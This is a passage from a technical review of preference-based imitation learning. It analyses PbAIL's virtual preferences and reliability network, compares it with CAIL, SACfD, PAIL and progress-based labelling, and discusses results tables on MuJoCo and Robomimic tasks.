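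Zhang and Kashima's experiments give mixed evidence for using the reward in this way. They removed the inputs from Deep Crowd-BT one after another in two games. In Seaquest, removing the other annotators' labels hardly changed performance, but also removing the reward-based input lowered it significantly. In Breakout, performance fell without the other labels, and also removing the reward-based input raised it to slightly above the full model's. Zhang and Kashima suggest that the simpler model may have overfitted less. With three repetitions per game, it is hard to conclude more than that the reward-based input sometimes helps.

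The trajectory index gives the network a rough measure of when the agent produced the step. The policy generally improves during training, so a step from a late trajectory is more likely to be better than a recorded one. The network can therefore learn that labels against late trajectories are more likely to be wrong than labels against early ones.

The index is coarse, though, because all steps in a trajectory share it. Good strides and the stumble at the end have the same index, so PbAIL's reliability network can separate them only by the reward difference. The network also receives no index for the recorded step, so it can detect a poor one only by its low learned reward. CAIL, by contrast, can give a low weight to the poor parts of its demonstrations.

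### Starting with full trust

Crowd-BT can settle on a bad solution if it starts from a poor guess. If the workers are better than random on average, Chen and colleagues recommend starting with full trust in every worker and fitting the scores first. Zhang and Kashima follow this advice with an initial phase, and so does PbAIL. A new agent performs poorly, so the recordings are probably better than its behaviour at first.

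PbAIL's initial phase lasts 10,000 updates, or 1% of the million training steps. It uses the loss

L_pref + L_virtual − average of log α(x, x′).

At first, the reward network trains as if every virtual preference were correct, and the last term pushes every α towards 1. The formula with α then replaces L_virtual, and both networks train on the combined loss.

The earlier model, Deep Crowd-BT, uses a reliability target of 0.99 in its initial phase and blocks the gradient from this target to the reward network, so that an artificial target cannot shape the reward. It then alternates between several reward updates and several reliability updates. PbAIL instead uses a target of 1 and updates both networks in the same step. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they block the gradient.

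A target of 1 could make the reliability slow to change later. If the network produces α through a sigmoid, as Deep Crowd-BT does, α responds very little when it is almost at 1. In the example with Δ = −4, the gradient that reaches the sigmoid's input is about 65 times smaller at α = 0.9999 than at α = 0.99 (my calculation, not the paper's). Weight decay on the reliability network should discourage such extreme outputs. Zhang and colleagues use it on all seven of their tasks except Ant and Hopper.

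During the same 10,000 updates, the actor trains by behavioural cloning as well as its usual soft actor-critic updates. Zhang and colleagues added the cloning to make training more stable, and it should also bring the agent near the recorded behaviour sooner. On Pusher, for example, the arm may sooner reach the cylinder, where the offline preferences apply.

However, behavioural cloning weakens the reason for trusting the labels. If the agent copied the recordings perfectly, a random recorded step would be no better on average than a random step by the agent, and the rule would be right about half the time, but the initial loss would still push α towards 1. This may not matter much, because copying errors compound over an episode, so the recordings probably stay better than the agent's behaviour for a while.

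### Two explanations for the same label

The likelihood has a symmetry that Zhang and colleagues do not discuss. Replacing r with −r and α with 1 − α swaps the two terms in the formula for P and leaves their sum unchanged. For example, the loss is 0.12 both when Δ = −4 and α = 0.1 and when Δ = 4 and α = 0.9. In the first case the agent's step is better and the label is probably wrong, while in the second the recorded step is better and the label is probably right. Virtual preferences alone cannot distinguish these explanations, however many the system generates.

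A fixed α of 0.95 does not have this problem, because flipping the reward then changes the likelihood. But with α fixed at this value, the model can never rate a label as more likely wrong than right.

In PbAIL, the offline preferences break the symmetry for recorded behaviour. Their loss does not contain α, so reversing the reward would greatly increase this loss. The initial phase also favours one side of the symmetry because it trains the reward while α is close to 1.

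Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, show how much the starting point can matter in a related model. They give each annotator a trust value, which can be negative, and use σ(trust × Δ) as the probability of a preference, where Δ is the reward difference. Again, flipping the signs of the reward and all trust values leaves every probability unchanged. They tested the model on artificial data with four simulated annotators and no learning agent, in 200 runs per set-up. The table shows how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction.

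| Annotators | Reward starts at zero, equal trust | Large random starting reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

If the model starts with equal trust in all annotators and no reward differences, its first updates follow the majority, and the trust values then adapt to the resulting reward. If it starts with a large random reward, that reward can determine which annotators the model trusts before it has learned from their answers. PbAIL's initial phase resembles the first case, and early virtual preferences are probably mostly right, so PbAIL has a good chance of starting in the right direction.

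But the comparison is only partly reassuring. Hosseini and colleagues give each annotator one trust value for all their answers, so a mistake in the reward on one pair has little effect on that value. PbAIL's reliability value can differ from pair to pair, and the reward difference is one of its inputs. The ambiguity can therefore arise separately for each kind of behaviour.

To see how far this could go, suppose the reliability network were flexible enough to give any α to any pair. (This is another calculation that is not in the paper.) For a pair with Δ above zero, the loss is lowest at α = 1. For a pair with Δ below zero, it is lowest at α = 0. With these choices, the loss is

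log(1 + e^(−|Δ|)),

which depends on the size of the reward difference and not on its direction. A difference of 4 points gives a loss of 0.02, whichever step has the higher reward. Any reward function that separates the two steps in every pair could then reach a virtual loss near zero just by growing larger. The virtual preferences would no longer provide any information about what is good, and would only reinforce the reward's existing opinion.

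On Pusher, this could bring back the original problem. In the earlier example, the plain virtual loss corrects a reward that is 0.2 higher for an arm waving in an empty corner than for a recorded push. If α drops from 1 to 0, the loss on that pair falls from 0.80 to 0.60, and the update raises the reward for waving. A low reliability is right when the agent has found a better way to push the cylinder, but it can be just as low when the reward is wrong about a new behaviour. Both cases produce a negative Δ and can occur late in training, so neither input distinguishes them.

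The real reliability network is less flexible than this, and it initially gives the labels nearly full weight. If the agent waves its arm during the first 10,000 updates, the reward for waving should fall while the labels still have their full effect. Spectral normalisation and weight decay also limit how sharply the reward can change. The danger is greater for bad behaviour that the agent discovers later and that is unlike anything in the offline preferences. Whether the reward for that behaviour or the reliability of its labels falls first then depends on learning rates and on how the two networks extrapolate.

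Chen and colleagues also suggest that, for crowds with many unreliable workers, each worker's reliability be initialised from a few comparisons with known answers. In PbAIL, people would have to provide these answers by comparing recorded behaviour with the agent's own, including its later behaviour. A few comparisons might be enough to show when the agent has become better than the recorded behaviour, but they would have to be made during training, which offline preferences were supposed to avoid.

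## What the 2024 experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested PbAIL on seven MuJoCo tasks. It did well when a simulated annotator correctly labelled over a thousand pairs of clips. With fewer labels, or with labels from real people, it sometimes did no better than the recordings it had learned from. This is consistent with the concern that the reliability estimates depend too heavily on the learned reward.

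### Recordings, labels and competing methods

In five of the tasks (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer), a robot has to move forward quickly. In HumanoidStandup, a humanoid has to get up from the ground. Pusher is the task with the arm and the white cylinder. For each task, Zhang and colleagues trained five soft actor-critic agents on the true reward for five million steps. A normalised return of 1 corresponds to the final performance of these agents, and 0 to that of an untrained policy.

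To get mediocre recordings, they recorded ten trajectories from an early version of each agent, when it had reached 20% of its final performance. They call these 50 trajectories the *novice* dataset. Its average normalised return is between 0.22 and 0.29 on five tasks, but 0.37 on Pusher and 0.51 on HumanoidStandup, which leaves less room for improvement on those two tasks.

The simulated annotator labelled all 1,225 pairs among 50 clips, one from each trajectory. At the rate Ibarz and colleagues assumed, a person would need a little over an hour and a half to label them, and would make some mistakes.

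The experiments compared PbAIL with three other methods. The simplest trains a reward network on the offline preferences for 10,000 updates, then keeps it fixed while soft actor-critic learns. The second, SACfD, uses the same fixed reward but adds behavioural cloning. Its actor copies the recordings for 10,000 updates, and after that copies a recorded action only if the critic rates it above the actor's own first choice. The third, CAIL, uses the preferences to weight the recordings and then imitates them. Zhang and colleagues also tested a plain version of PbAIL that treats every virtual preference as fully reliable.

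Each method trained for one million steps, in five runs with different random seeds. The table gives the average normalised return and the standard deviation across runs. For reference, the first two columns give the average return of the recordings and the return of soft actor-critic after a million steps with the true reward.

| Task | Recordings | True reward | PbAIL | Plain PbAIL | CAIL | With cloning (SACfD) | Preferences only |
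| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 0.30 ± 0.04 | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.57 ± 0.09 | −0.35 ± 0.02 |
| Walker2d | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.58 ± 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.46 ± 0.14 | 0.61 ± 0.25 | 0.53 ± 0.17 |
| Hopper | 0.29 | 0.95 | 1.13 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.07 | 0.83 ± 0.20 | 0.66 ± 0.25 | 0.73 ± 0.28 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.76 ± 0.05 | 0.25 ± 0.02 | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.44 ± 0.20 | 0.22 ± 0.23 |
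| HumanoidStandup | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.64 ± 0.15 | 0.55 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.15 | 0.05 ± 0.17 | 0.05 ± 0.30 |
| Pusher | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.71 ± 0.09 | 0.39 ± 0.06 | 0.22 ± 0.34 | −4.55 ± 0.85 | −4.23 ± 0.72 |
| Swimmer | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.12 ± 0.19 | 0.30 ± 0.05 | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.13 ± 0.10 | 0.19 ± 0.07 |

PbAIL scored higher than preferences alone on six of the seven tasks. Five of those differences are at least three times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but the sixth, on Walker2d, could easily be. PbAIL also clearly outscored CAIL on Ant, Hopper and Pusher. The two scored about the same on HalfCheetah, and five runs are too few to tell which is better on Walker2d and HumanoidStandup.

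On Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah, PbAIL beat soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. PbAIL started with 50 recordings and a cloning phase, whereas soft actor-critic started from scratch and had only a million steps, so the result doesn't show that the learned reward was better than the true one. CAIL also beat soft actor-critic on HalfCheetah.

### What each part contributes

Pusher provides the best evidence for virtual preferences. With preferences alone, the arm did far worse than an untrained one, with a raw return of about −220 compared with −59. The standard Pusher reward penalizes strong torques, so the arm was probably thrashing about, as one would expect if the learned reward is too high somewhere outside the recordings.

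Cloning did not help on Pusher. SACfD stops copying a recorded action when the critic rates the actor's own action higher, and the critic learns from the faulty reward. Once the agent finds a spuriously high reward in an empty corner, cloning therefore no longer protects it. Plain PbAIL uses comparisons that lower the reward in that corner, and it scored 0.39, about the same as the recordings.

The gain on Ant looks equally large, but its cause is less clear. Cloning alone raised the score from −0.35 to 0.57, most of the way to PbAIL's 0.72, while plain PbAIL reached only 0.30. On this task, keeping the agent close to the recorded behaviour worked better than comparing the two and always preferring the recordings.

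Zhang and colleagues say that virtual preferences work because plain PbAIL outperformed preferences alone, particularly on Ant, HumanoidStandup and Pusher. But their table also shows plain PbAIL doing worse than preferences alone on Hopper, where it scored 0.31 against 0.73, and on Walker2d. Fully trusting virtual preferences prevents the worst failures, but it seems to keep the agent's performance at the level of the demonstrations.

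On every task except Walker2d, plain PbAIL scores close to the recordings, between 0.02 and 0.07 above them. Scores should be close if training settles where the agent's occupancy measure matches the recorded one. They might be slightly higher because old, clumsy behaviour in the replay buffer can push the agent slightly past its data. But the difference might also come from the evaluation, since Zhang and colleagues tested each policy without its usual randomness.

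Estimating the reliability of the virtual preferences made the agent perform much better than the demonstrations on Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Pusher. On HumanoidStandup, the gain from 0.55 to 0.64 was smaller than the noise.

The reliability estimate also fixed the failure on Walker2d, where the plain agent was no better than a random policy. The plain agent may have fallen over because the reward's constant was too low. A reliability estimate does not determine that constant either, but it weakens the push against the agent's own steps. Their rewards become less negative, so the robot has less incentive to end the episode by falling.

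On Swimmer, PbAIL scored 0.12 with the reliability estimate and 0.30 without it, while the recordings scored 0.28. The difference between the two versions is about twice its standard error, so it could be chance, but PbAIL also stayed well below the recordings on Swimmer in every other experiment with simulated labels. One possible explanation is that the network learned a poor reward for swimming from the offline preferences, which then led the reliability network to discount correct virtual preferences. The agent with preferences alone also scored below the recordings, which is consistent with this explanation. Zhang and colleagues do not report how well the learned reward orders the recorded swimming trajectories, which would be a direct check.

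The reported results do not include the reliabilities that the network learned. If the method works as intended, reliability should start high and fall mainly for comparisons in which the agent's step is better. But the same returns could also come from a network that gradually lowers the reliability of all virtual preferences towards one half. A fixed schedule that phases out these preferences might then do just as well. The experiments did not test such a schedule or a constant reliability, like the 0.95 implicit in the Atari study.

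### Ranking the agent's own trajectories

Zhang and colleagues also examined the learned rewards directly, because returns alone do not show that distribution shift caused the failures. They saved ten versions of each agent early in training and ran each version to produce trajectories. They ranked the trajectories by learned return and, separately, by true return.

*Kendall's rank correlation* measures how well two such rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of trajectories that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Five trajectories make ten pairs, so if the rankings agree on nine of them, the correlation is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0, and reversed ones give −1.

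For this test, the agents learned from a second, somewhat better set of recordings with 1,225 labels. On Ant and Pusher, the reward trained on preferences alone failed to order the agent's trajectories correctly. The reward in SACfD did better on Ant but failed on Pusher. PbAIL's reward ordered the trajectories well on Ant, Pusher and HalfCheetah, the only three tasks in the published plots.

This supports the diagnosis of distribution shift, but the test is flawed because Zhang and colleagues scored each method's reward on trajectories from that method's own agent, so the correlation depends on the agent as well as the reward. SACfD learns its reward in the same way as the method with preferences alone, and from the same labels. If its reward looks better on Ant, that is probably because cloning kept the agent closer to the recordings, where the reward was already accurate. A failing agent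 may also produce trajectories so similar in quality that their order is mostly noise, so a low correlation could partly result from bad training.

A fairer test would score several rewards on the same trajectories. Cao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Limited Preference Aided Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, did something close to this. Their method, PAIL, learns a reward from comparisons of demonstrations but does not train the agent on it directly. PAIL uses it to give better demonstrations more weight, and an adversarial method then imitates the weighted set. Cao and colleagues took this preference reward, learned from 60 comparisons, and measured its correlation with the true reward on three sets of behaviour. (They used Pearson's correlation, which compares the values themselves instead of their order.)

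On cheetah run, a task similar to HalfCheetah, the correlation was 0.86 on the demonstrations. It fell to 0.60 on the replay buffer of an agent that had started by cloning them, and to 0.12 on the buffer of an agent that had learned without them. On Walker2d, the corresponding correlations were 0.91, 0.70 and 0.65. Since the reward is the same in all three cases, only the change in behaviour can explain the drop. These results show distribution shift more cleanly than the Kendall test does, and also how much cloning can hide it, at least on cheetah run.

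Early training is the right time to test for the Pusher failure, but the reversal that virtual preferences can cause should appear later, once the agent performs better than the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the test at that stage, or on plain PbAIL, where a reversal is most likely. Their test also ranks whole trajectories, but the agent learns from the reward for each step. Those step rewards can be less accurate than the rankings, as in the Atari study.

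### Fewer labels

A second experiment used the same novice recordings with 300 labels instead of 1,225. The last column repeats PbAIL's score with all 1,225 labels.

| Task | Recordings | Preferences only, 300 | CAIL, 300 | PbAIL, 300 | PbAIL, 1,225 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 0.23 | −0.37 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Walker2d | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Hopper | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 1.13 |
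| HalfCheetah | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Pusher | 0.37 | −4.55 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Swimmer | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

On Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, PbAIL scored lower than both the recordings and the agent with preferences alone, so adding virtual preferences seems to have hurt performance on those tasks. The drop on HalfCheetah, from 0.76 to 0.14, is too large to be noise. PbAIL's average over the seven tasks fell from 0.67 to 0.43, while CAIL's stayed at about 0.5.

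The reliability network depends on the learned reward, which would explain this. With fewer offline preferences, the reward is less accurate, and the network may mark correct virtual preferences as wrong. Plain PbAIL does not have this weakness. On HalfCheetah it scored 0.25 with the full set of labels, and since its score depends mostly on the virtual preferences, it might have scored about the same with 300. Zhang and colleagues did not run it with 300 labels, so there is no ablation for the case in which the reliability estimate looks most harmful.

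Zhang and colleagues conclude that with fewer labels, the methods that learn a reward from preferences get much worse, while CAIL tends to get better. Both claims are a little too strong. Learning from preferences alone did better with 300 labels than with 1,225 on three of the seven tasks. CAIL did better with 300 on five, but most of those gains are tiny, and none is much larger than its standard error. They suggest that CAIL can fit its weights more easily to fewer comparisons, which may be right, but the gains may also be due to chance.

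The choice of the 300 pairs also matters, because they are all the possible pairs among 25 of the 50 clips, and the other 25 never appear in an offline preference. If an annotator makes no mistakes, their answers form a single ranking, and merge sort, a standard sorting procedure, can find the ranking of all 50 clips with at most 237 comparisons. That ranking determines all 1,225 labels. The experiment therefore measures the effect of leaving half the clips unranked more than the effect of having less of an annotator's time. Real annotators make mistakes, so some redundancy would be worthwhile, but hardly enough to justify 1,225 labels.

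### Better recordings

The second set of recordings, the *mixture* dataset, also has 50 trajectories, half from the novice policies and half from other saved versions of the agents. The results with 1,225 labels were as follows.

| Task | Recordings | Preferences only | With cloning (SACfD) | CAIL | PbAIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 0.34 | −0.33 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Walker2d | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
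| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.52 | 0.06 | no valid result | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Pusher | 0.45 | −5.26 | −5.05 | −0.10 | 0.66 |
| Swimmer | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

With better recordings, PbAIL's score on Ant fell from 0.72 to 0.59, far more than the variation between runs, and its scores elsewhere hardly changed. CAIL improved clearly on Ant and Walker2d and less on Hopper. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that direct imitation is the better choice when good trajectories are easy to collect, and that PbAIL is better when preferences are easy to collect.

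This is sensible practical advice, but the evidence for it comes from the walking and hopping robots. CAIL got worse on Pusher and Swimmer, and its average over the seven tasks did not rise. PbAIL was still the only method to beat the recordings on Pusher. SACfD failed badly on Pusher but led on Ant and Walker2d, so cloning can be enough if the recordings are decent and the task does not lead the agent far from them.

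### Labels from real people

An appendix table gives results on human preferences for Hopper and Walker2d. The "medium-expert" recordings come from both a half-trained policy and an expert, and the "medium-replay" recordings come from the replay buffer of an agent in training.

| Recordings | Average return of recordings | True reward | PbAIL | CAIL | With cloning (SACfD) | Preferences only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
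| Hopper, medium-expert | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 ± 0.36 | 1.07 ± 0.10 | 0.44 ± 0.12 | 0.57 ± 0.23 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.45 ± 0.13 | 0.43 ± 0.14 | 0.28 ± 0.26 | 0.28 ± 0.19 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.73 ± 0.35 | 0.90 ± 0.05 | 0.21 ± 0.05 | 0.06 ± 0.07 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 0.14 | 0.69 | −0.01 ± 0.08 | 0.44 ± 0.15 | 0.08 ± 0.12 | 0.10 ± 0.10 |

PbAIL scored highest on one of the four datasets, but its 0.02 lead over CAIL was too small to be meaningful given the variation in the results. It scored below the recordings on the other three. Two of those differences were also too small to be meaningful, but on the medium-replay recordings for Walker2d, PbAIL's agent did no better than a random policy. CAIL scored above the recordings on all four datasets.

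These results deserve more than an appendix table, because human labels are closer to the method's intended use than 1,225 perfect ones. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss the human results in their analysis, and they call PbAIL competitive based on the three experiments with simulated labels.

Human labelling mistakes may partly explain the poor scores. PbAIL estimates how reliable its virtual preferences are, but its loss on the offline preferences, which the rest of the method depends on, does not allow for errors. If a person marks a stumble as better than a stride, PbAIL trains its reward function on the mistake at full weight, then feeds the distorted reward into the reliability network. CAIL uses the same labels only to adjust the weights of recorded behaviour, so a few wrong labels should do less damage.

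The kind of recordings also differs from the main experiments, so human error may not be the main cause. Soft actor-critic with the true reward doesn't use the recordings, so its Hopper score should be about the same in both rows of the true-reward column. Instead, it is 0.66 in one and 0.14 in the other, compared with 0.95 in the main experiments. Without an explanation for this, the human results are a reason to doubt PbAIL, but they are not reliable enough to settle much.

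### Weak points in the design

Zhang and colleagues describe SACfD as an extension of the Atari method of Ibarz and colleagues, but it uses only that method's cloning and leaves out its automatic labels, the part most like virtual preferences. The experiments therefore don't compare PbAIL with its closest predecessor.

The omission leaves the main new idea untested. PbAIL keeps renewing its comparisons as the agent changes, whereas the Atari labels stayed fixed. On Pusher, a fixed batch of comparisons between the recordings and a clumsy early agent might already train the reward network to give waving in an empty corner a low reward, without later penalizing the agent as it improves. An experiment testing fixed and renewed comparisons side by side would show how much the renewal adds, and whether that justifies estimating reliability.

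The tuning favours PbAIL to some extent. Zhang and colleagues chose the strength of weight decay for each task by trying three values for the reward network and three for the reliability network. The methods with a fixed reward used the same reward network setting as PbAIL, and it is unclear which method's results decided that setting. PbAIL also had a second setting to tune, for its reliability network, which the other methods lacked.

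Picking the best of several noisy averages also makes a method look better than it is. On HumanoidStandup, PbAIL's runs have a standard deviation of 0.15, so an average over five runs has a standard error of about 0.07. If nine settings were equally good, the highest of their nine averages would still be about 0.10 too high, more than PbAIL's 0.09 lead over its plain version. This calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes that the search used the same runs as the reported results. The large differences on Hopper and Pusher would remain after such a correction.

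A user without a reward function would have trouble tuning PbAIL, because comparing settings by true return requires the true reward. The paper lists only one setting per task, with no separate values for 300 labels. If the search used the full set of labels, some of PbAIL's losses with fewer labels could come from settings that no longer suited the data.

The description of the mixture dataset is inconsistent. According to the main text, its quality is 0.1 to 0.2 higher than that of the novice dataset. But according to the appendix, the five additional policies had reached 20% of final performance, the same as the novice policies, so the quality should be unchanged. On Hopper, the average reported return is 0.29 for the novice dataset and 0.49 for the mixture. If half of the mixture is at the novice level, the other half must average 2 × 0.49 − 0.29 = 0.69. The same calculation gives values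 between 0.45 and 0.53 on the other six tasks. The additional policies were therefore probably at about half of final performance, and the second "20%" looks like a copying error.

All the recordings in the main experiments come from soft actor-critic agents, the same kind of agent that learns from them. The learning agent's behaviour may therefore resemble the recordings more than it would if a person had operated the robot. Orsini and colleagues' warning about testing only with artificial demonstrations also applies here.

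### Later comparisons

*Online Policy Learning from Offline Preferences* is a preprint from March 2024. No peer-reviewed version or independent replication seems to have appeared. A bibliographic page for its second author, *han bao 002*, still listed it only as a preprint in December 2025. The results therefore rest on one group's experiments, with five runs per setting.

The closest thing to an outside test is of a related method by Taranovic and colleagues, which trains one network on demonstrations and preferences together. Cao and colleagues tried it on five MuJoCo tasks, using imperfect demonstrations with an average normalised return of 0.50. It reached 0.32 with 60 preference comparisons and 0.28 with 1,400, while an adversarial method that ignored the comparisons reached 0.48. Adding the preference loss therefore seems to have made imitation worse with either number of comparisons.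 The size of the gap is uncertain, because Cao and colleagues had to write their own version of the method when no code was available, and they were testing it as a competitor to PAIL. But the result resembles that of plain PbAIL, which also adds a preference loss to a comparison with imperfect demonstrations and also fails to perform much better than them.

PAIL averaged 0.86 on the same tasks with 60 comparisons. It gives better demonstrations more weight and adds the agent's most promising trajectories to the demonstrations every 100,000 steps, so the standard of comparison rises as the agent improves. In a test on Walker2d, two comparisons raised the return by almost 0.4, and the benefit levelled off at about 20 comparisons.

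PAIL can be roughly compared with PbAIL on Walker2d, where both groups used recordings of similar quality. Converted back to raw returns, PAIL's score was about 2,750, from demonstrations averaging 1,490. PbAIL scored about 2,710 with 1,225 labels and only 710 with 300, from recordings averaging 1,320. PAIL has an advantage because its annotator also judges some of the agent's new trajectories during training, which offline preferences rule out. The set-ups differ in other ways too, but PAIL still used far fewer labels. PAIL and CAIL both use preferences to decide which recordings to imitate, and both need few preferences to do so. PbAIL uses preferences to learn a reward for every step and then uses that reward to judge its own virtual labels, which appears to require many more.

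Distribution shift is still an active research problem. *PAWS* (2026) addresses it without comparing the agent with the recordings. It learns from offline preferences how much better or worse each action is than the alternatives, then updates the policy using the sum of these values over a whole segment of behaviour. Preferences between clips constrain these sums directly but leave the reward of each single step much less certain, so the policy no longer depends on it.

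## Methods that do not assume the demonstration always wins (2019–2026)

PbAIL starts with a label that always favours the demonstration and then estimates how often that label is wrong. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, instead measure how far each clip advances the task before choosing the label, using demonstrations as the reference, and prefer the clip that advances it further. A clip of the agent's behaviour can therefore be preferred to a clip of a demonstration.

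The method starts with a policy trained by behavioural cloning that succeeds in roughly 40% of attempts. This policy attempts the task 500 times, and the system stores these attempts, called *rollouts*, without anyone judging them. It then pools the rollouts with the demonstrations, draws pairs of clips from the pool and labels each pair automatically. Some pairs compare a demonstration with a rollout, as a virtual preference does, and others compare two rollouts.

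### Measuring progress along a demonstration

The measure of progress is *ordered coverage*, which Huey and colleagues introduced in 2025 for imitating a single video. It treats each frame of a demonstration as a small goal and checks whether a rollout reaches these goals in order.

A pretrained vision network first turns every camera image into a list of features. The system then compares the image at step t of the rollout with frame j of the demonstration:

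P(t, j) = exp(−λ · distance between the two images' features).

This match is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they differ more, at a rate set by λ. Coverage C(t, j) measures how well the rollout has passed through the first j frames, in order, by step t:

C(t, j) = max( C(t − 1, j), C(t, j − 1) · P(t, j) ).

The first option keeps the coverage the rollout had already achieved. The second extends the coverage of the earlier frames by matching frame j now. The progress score at step t is the coverage of every frame except the last, multiplied by the current match with the last frame.

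For example, a demonstration might have only three frames, in which the gripper is above a cube, then closed around it, then holding it in the air. The table shows a rollout that lifts the cube and then drops it.

| Step | What the robot does | Match with frames 1, 2 and 3 | Coverage of frames 1 and 2 | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Hovers above the cube | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
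| 2 | Grips the cube | 0.3, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| 3 | Lifts it | 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 4 | Drops it and hovers again | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

If the robot raised an empty gripper straight after step 1, its progress would reach only 0.24, even if the image matched the third frame as well as in step 3. A good final position can't make up for the coverage lost by skipping the grasp.

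The progress score can decrease over time, although Luu and colleagues state that it never does. Coverage never decreases, but the match with the last frame can, as it does in step 4, which lowers the score. This helps when labelling clips, because a clip in which the robot drops the cube should lose.

### From progress to labels

Scoring a clip by adding up the progress at each of its steps favours clips from late in a trajectory. For example, if the robot stands still at a progress of 0.7 for 100 steps at the end of a fairly successful rollout, that clip scores 70. A clip of the same length in which the robot advances steadily from 0 to 0.6 scores only about 30, so the clip of the robot standing still would be labelled as better.

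Luu and colleagues therefore score a clip by its change in progress, which is the progress at its last step minus the progress just before it began. The idle clip now scores 0 and the other scores 0.6. Because the clips in a pair are equally long, the score also favours faster progress. If a demonstrator hesitates for most of a clip while the agent keeps making progress, the agent's clip wins. The agent can learn to be faster than its demonstrators, but it still has to follow a route that one of them took.

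The system scores each clip against 10 to 40 demonstrations, depending on the task, and keeps the highest score, because a single demonstration would limit the agent to one strategy. Some operators might grasp a can from the side and others from above, and a clip of one approach would match a demonstration of the other poorly. On the Square task, keeping the highest score gave a success rate of 72.0%, compared with 52.7% for averaging the scores. The system takes the maximum separately for each clip, so a rollout can begin with one operator's strategy and finish with another's.

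The system also drops a pair if the two scores differ by less than a threshold. It tries thresholds of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 and uses the highest one that leaves enough pairs to train on. Progress can't exceed 1, so at a threshold of 0.6 the winning clip must contain at least 60% of the whole task, unless the losing clip undoes earlier progress. Short clips rarely contain that much, which may be why success on Square was lower with clips of 100 steps (54.3%) than with clips of 200 (72.0%).

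One of the two biases that probably remain favors later stages of the task. In the three-frame example, the three successful steps add 0.03, 0.22 and 0.49, because the score multiplies the matches with all the frames, including those the robot hasn't reached. A flawless approach to the cube could therefore lose to a mediocre lift. Luu and colleagues drew clips uniformly in their main experiments. In one additional experiment, they compared only clips that start at about the same level of progress, which should largely remove this bias.

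The other bias favours the demonstrations. The reference demonstrations are also in the pool of clips, and the published algorithm has no step that prevents a demonstration from being scored against itself, which would give a perfect match. The label can favour either clip, but the demonstration may still have an advantage.

### Training the policy without a reward function

Most methods so far fit a reward function to the comparisons and then train an agent on it. Luu and colleagues skip the reward function and train the policy directly, using contrastive preference learning, a 2024 method by Hejna and colleagues. For each clip, let

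G = Σₜ γ^t · log( π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) ),

where π is the policy in training and π_ref is the cloned policy it started from. G is positive if fine-tuning has made the clip's actions more likely overall, and negative if it has made them less likely. The loss for one pair is

−log σ( α · (G of the winning clip − G of the losing clip) ).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with G in place of the summed reward, and α is a scaling factor. (The policies in these experiments produce actions by gradually turning random noise into a movement. Their action probabilities are hard to compute, so the system uses the errors made in that process as a substitute.)

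The method has no learned reward that could be too high in an empty corner, so the Pusher failure can't occur in the same way. The agent's improved behavior is also never labeled as losing, because all the losing clips date from before fine-tuning. The automatic labels in Atari had the same safeguard and the same drawback. If the fine-tuned policy starts making a new mistake, no comparison will correct it unless someone collects new rollouts. Luu and colleagues collected rollouts only once.

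### Results on five manipulation tasks

Robomimic is a set of simulated tasks with demonstrations by human operators. A robot arm picks up a cube in Lift, moves a drink can to a bin in Can, and places a square nut on a rod in Square. In Transport, one arm hands a hammer to another, and in Tool Hang, a single arm assembles a frame and hangs a wrench on it. Luu and colleagues kept about 120 demonstrations per task (80 for Tool Hang), some by less skilled operators. They tested each policy on 50 episodes in each of three runs.

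The table shows success rates as percentages. The middle column uses labels from summed progress, and the last column uses labels from changes in progress.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Summed progress | Change in progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lift | 44.0 | 32.0 | 96.7 |
| Can | 42.7 | 70.7 | 89.3 |
| Square | 39.3 | 42.0 | 72.0 |
| Transport | about 40 | 47.3 | 58.7 |
| Tool Hang | about 40 | 41.3 | 56.0 |

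Fine-tuning with summed progress made the policy worse at Lift. Using the change in progress instead improved the policy on every task, usually by far more than the variation between runs.

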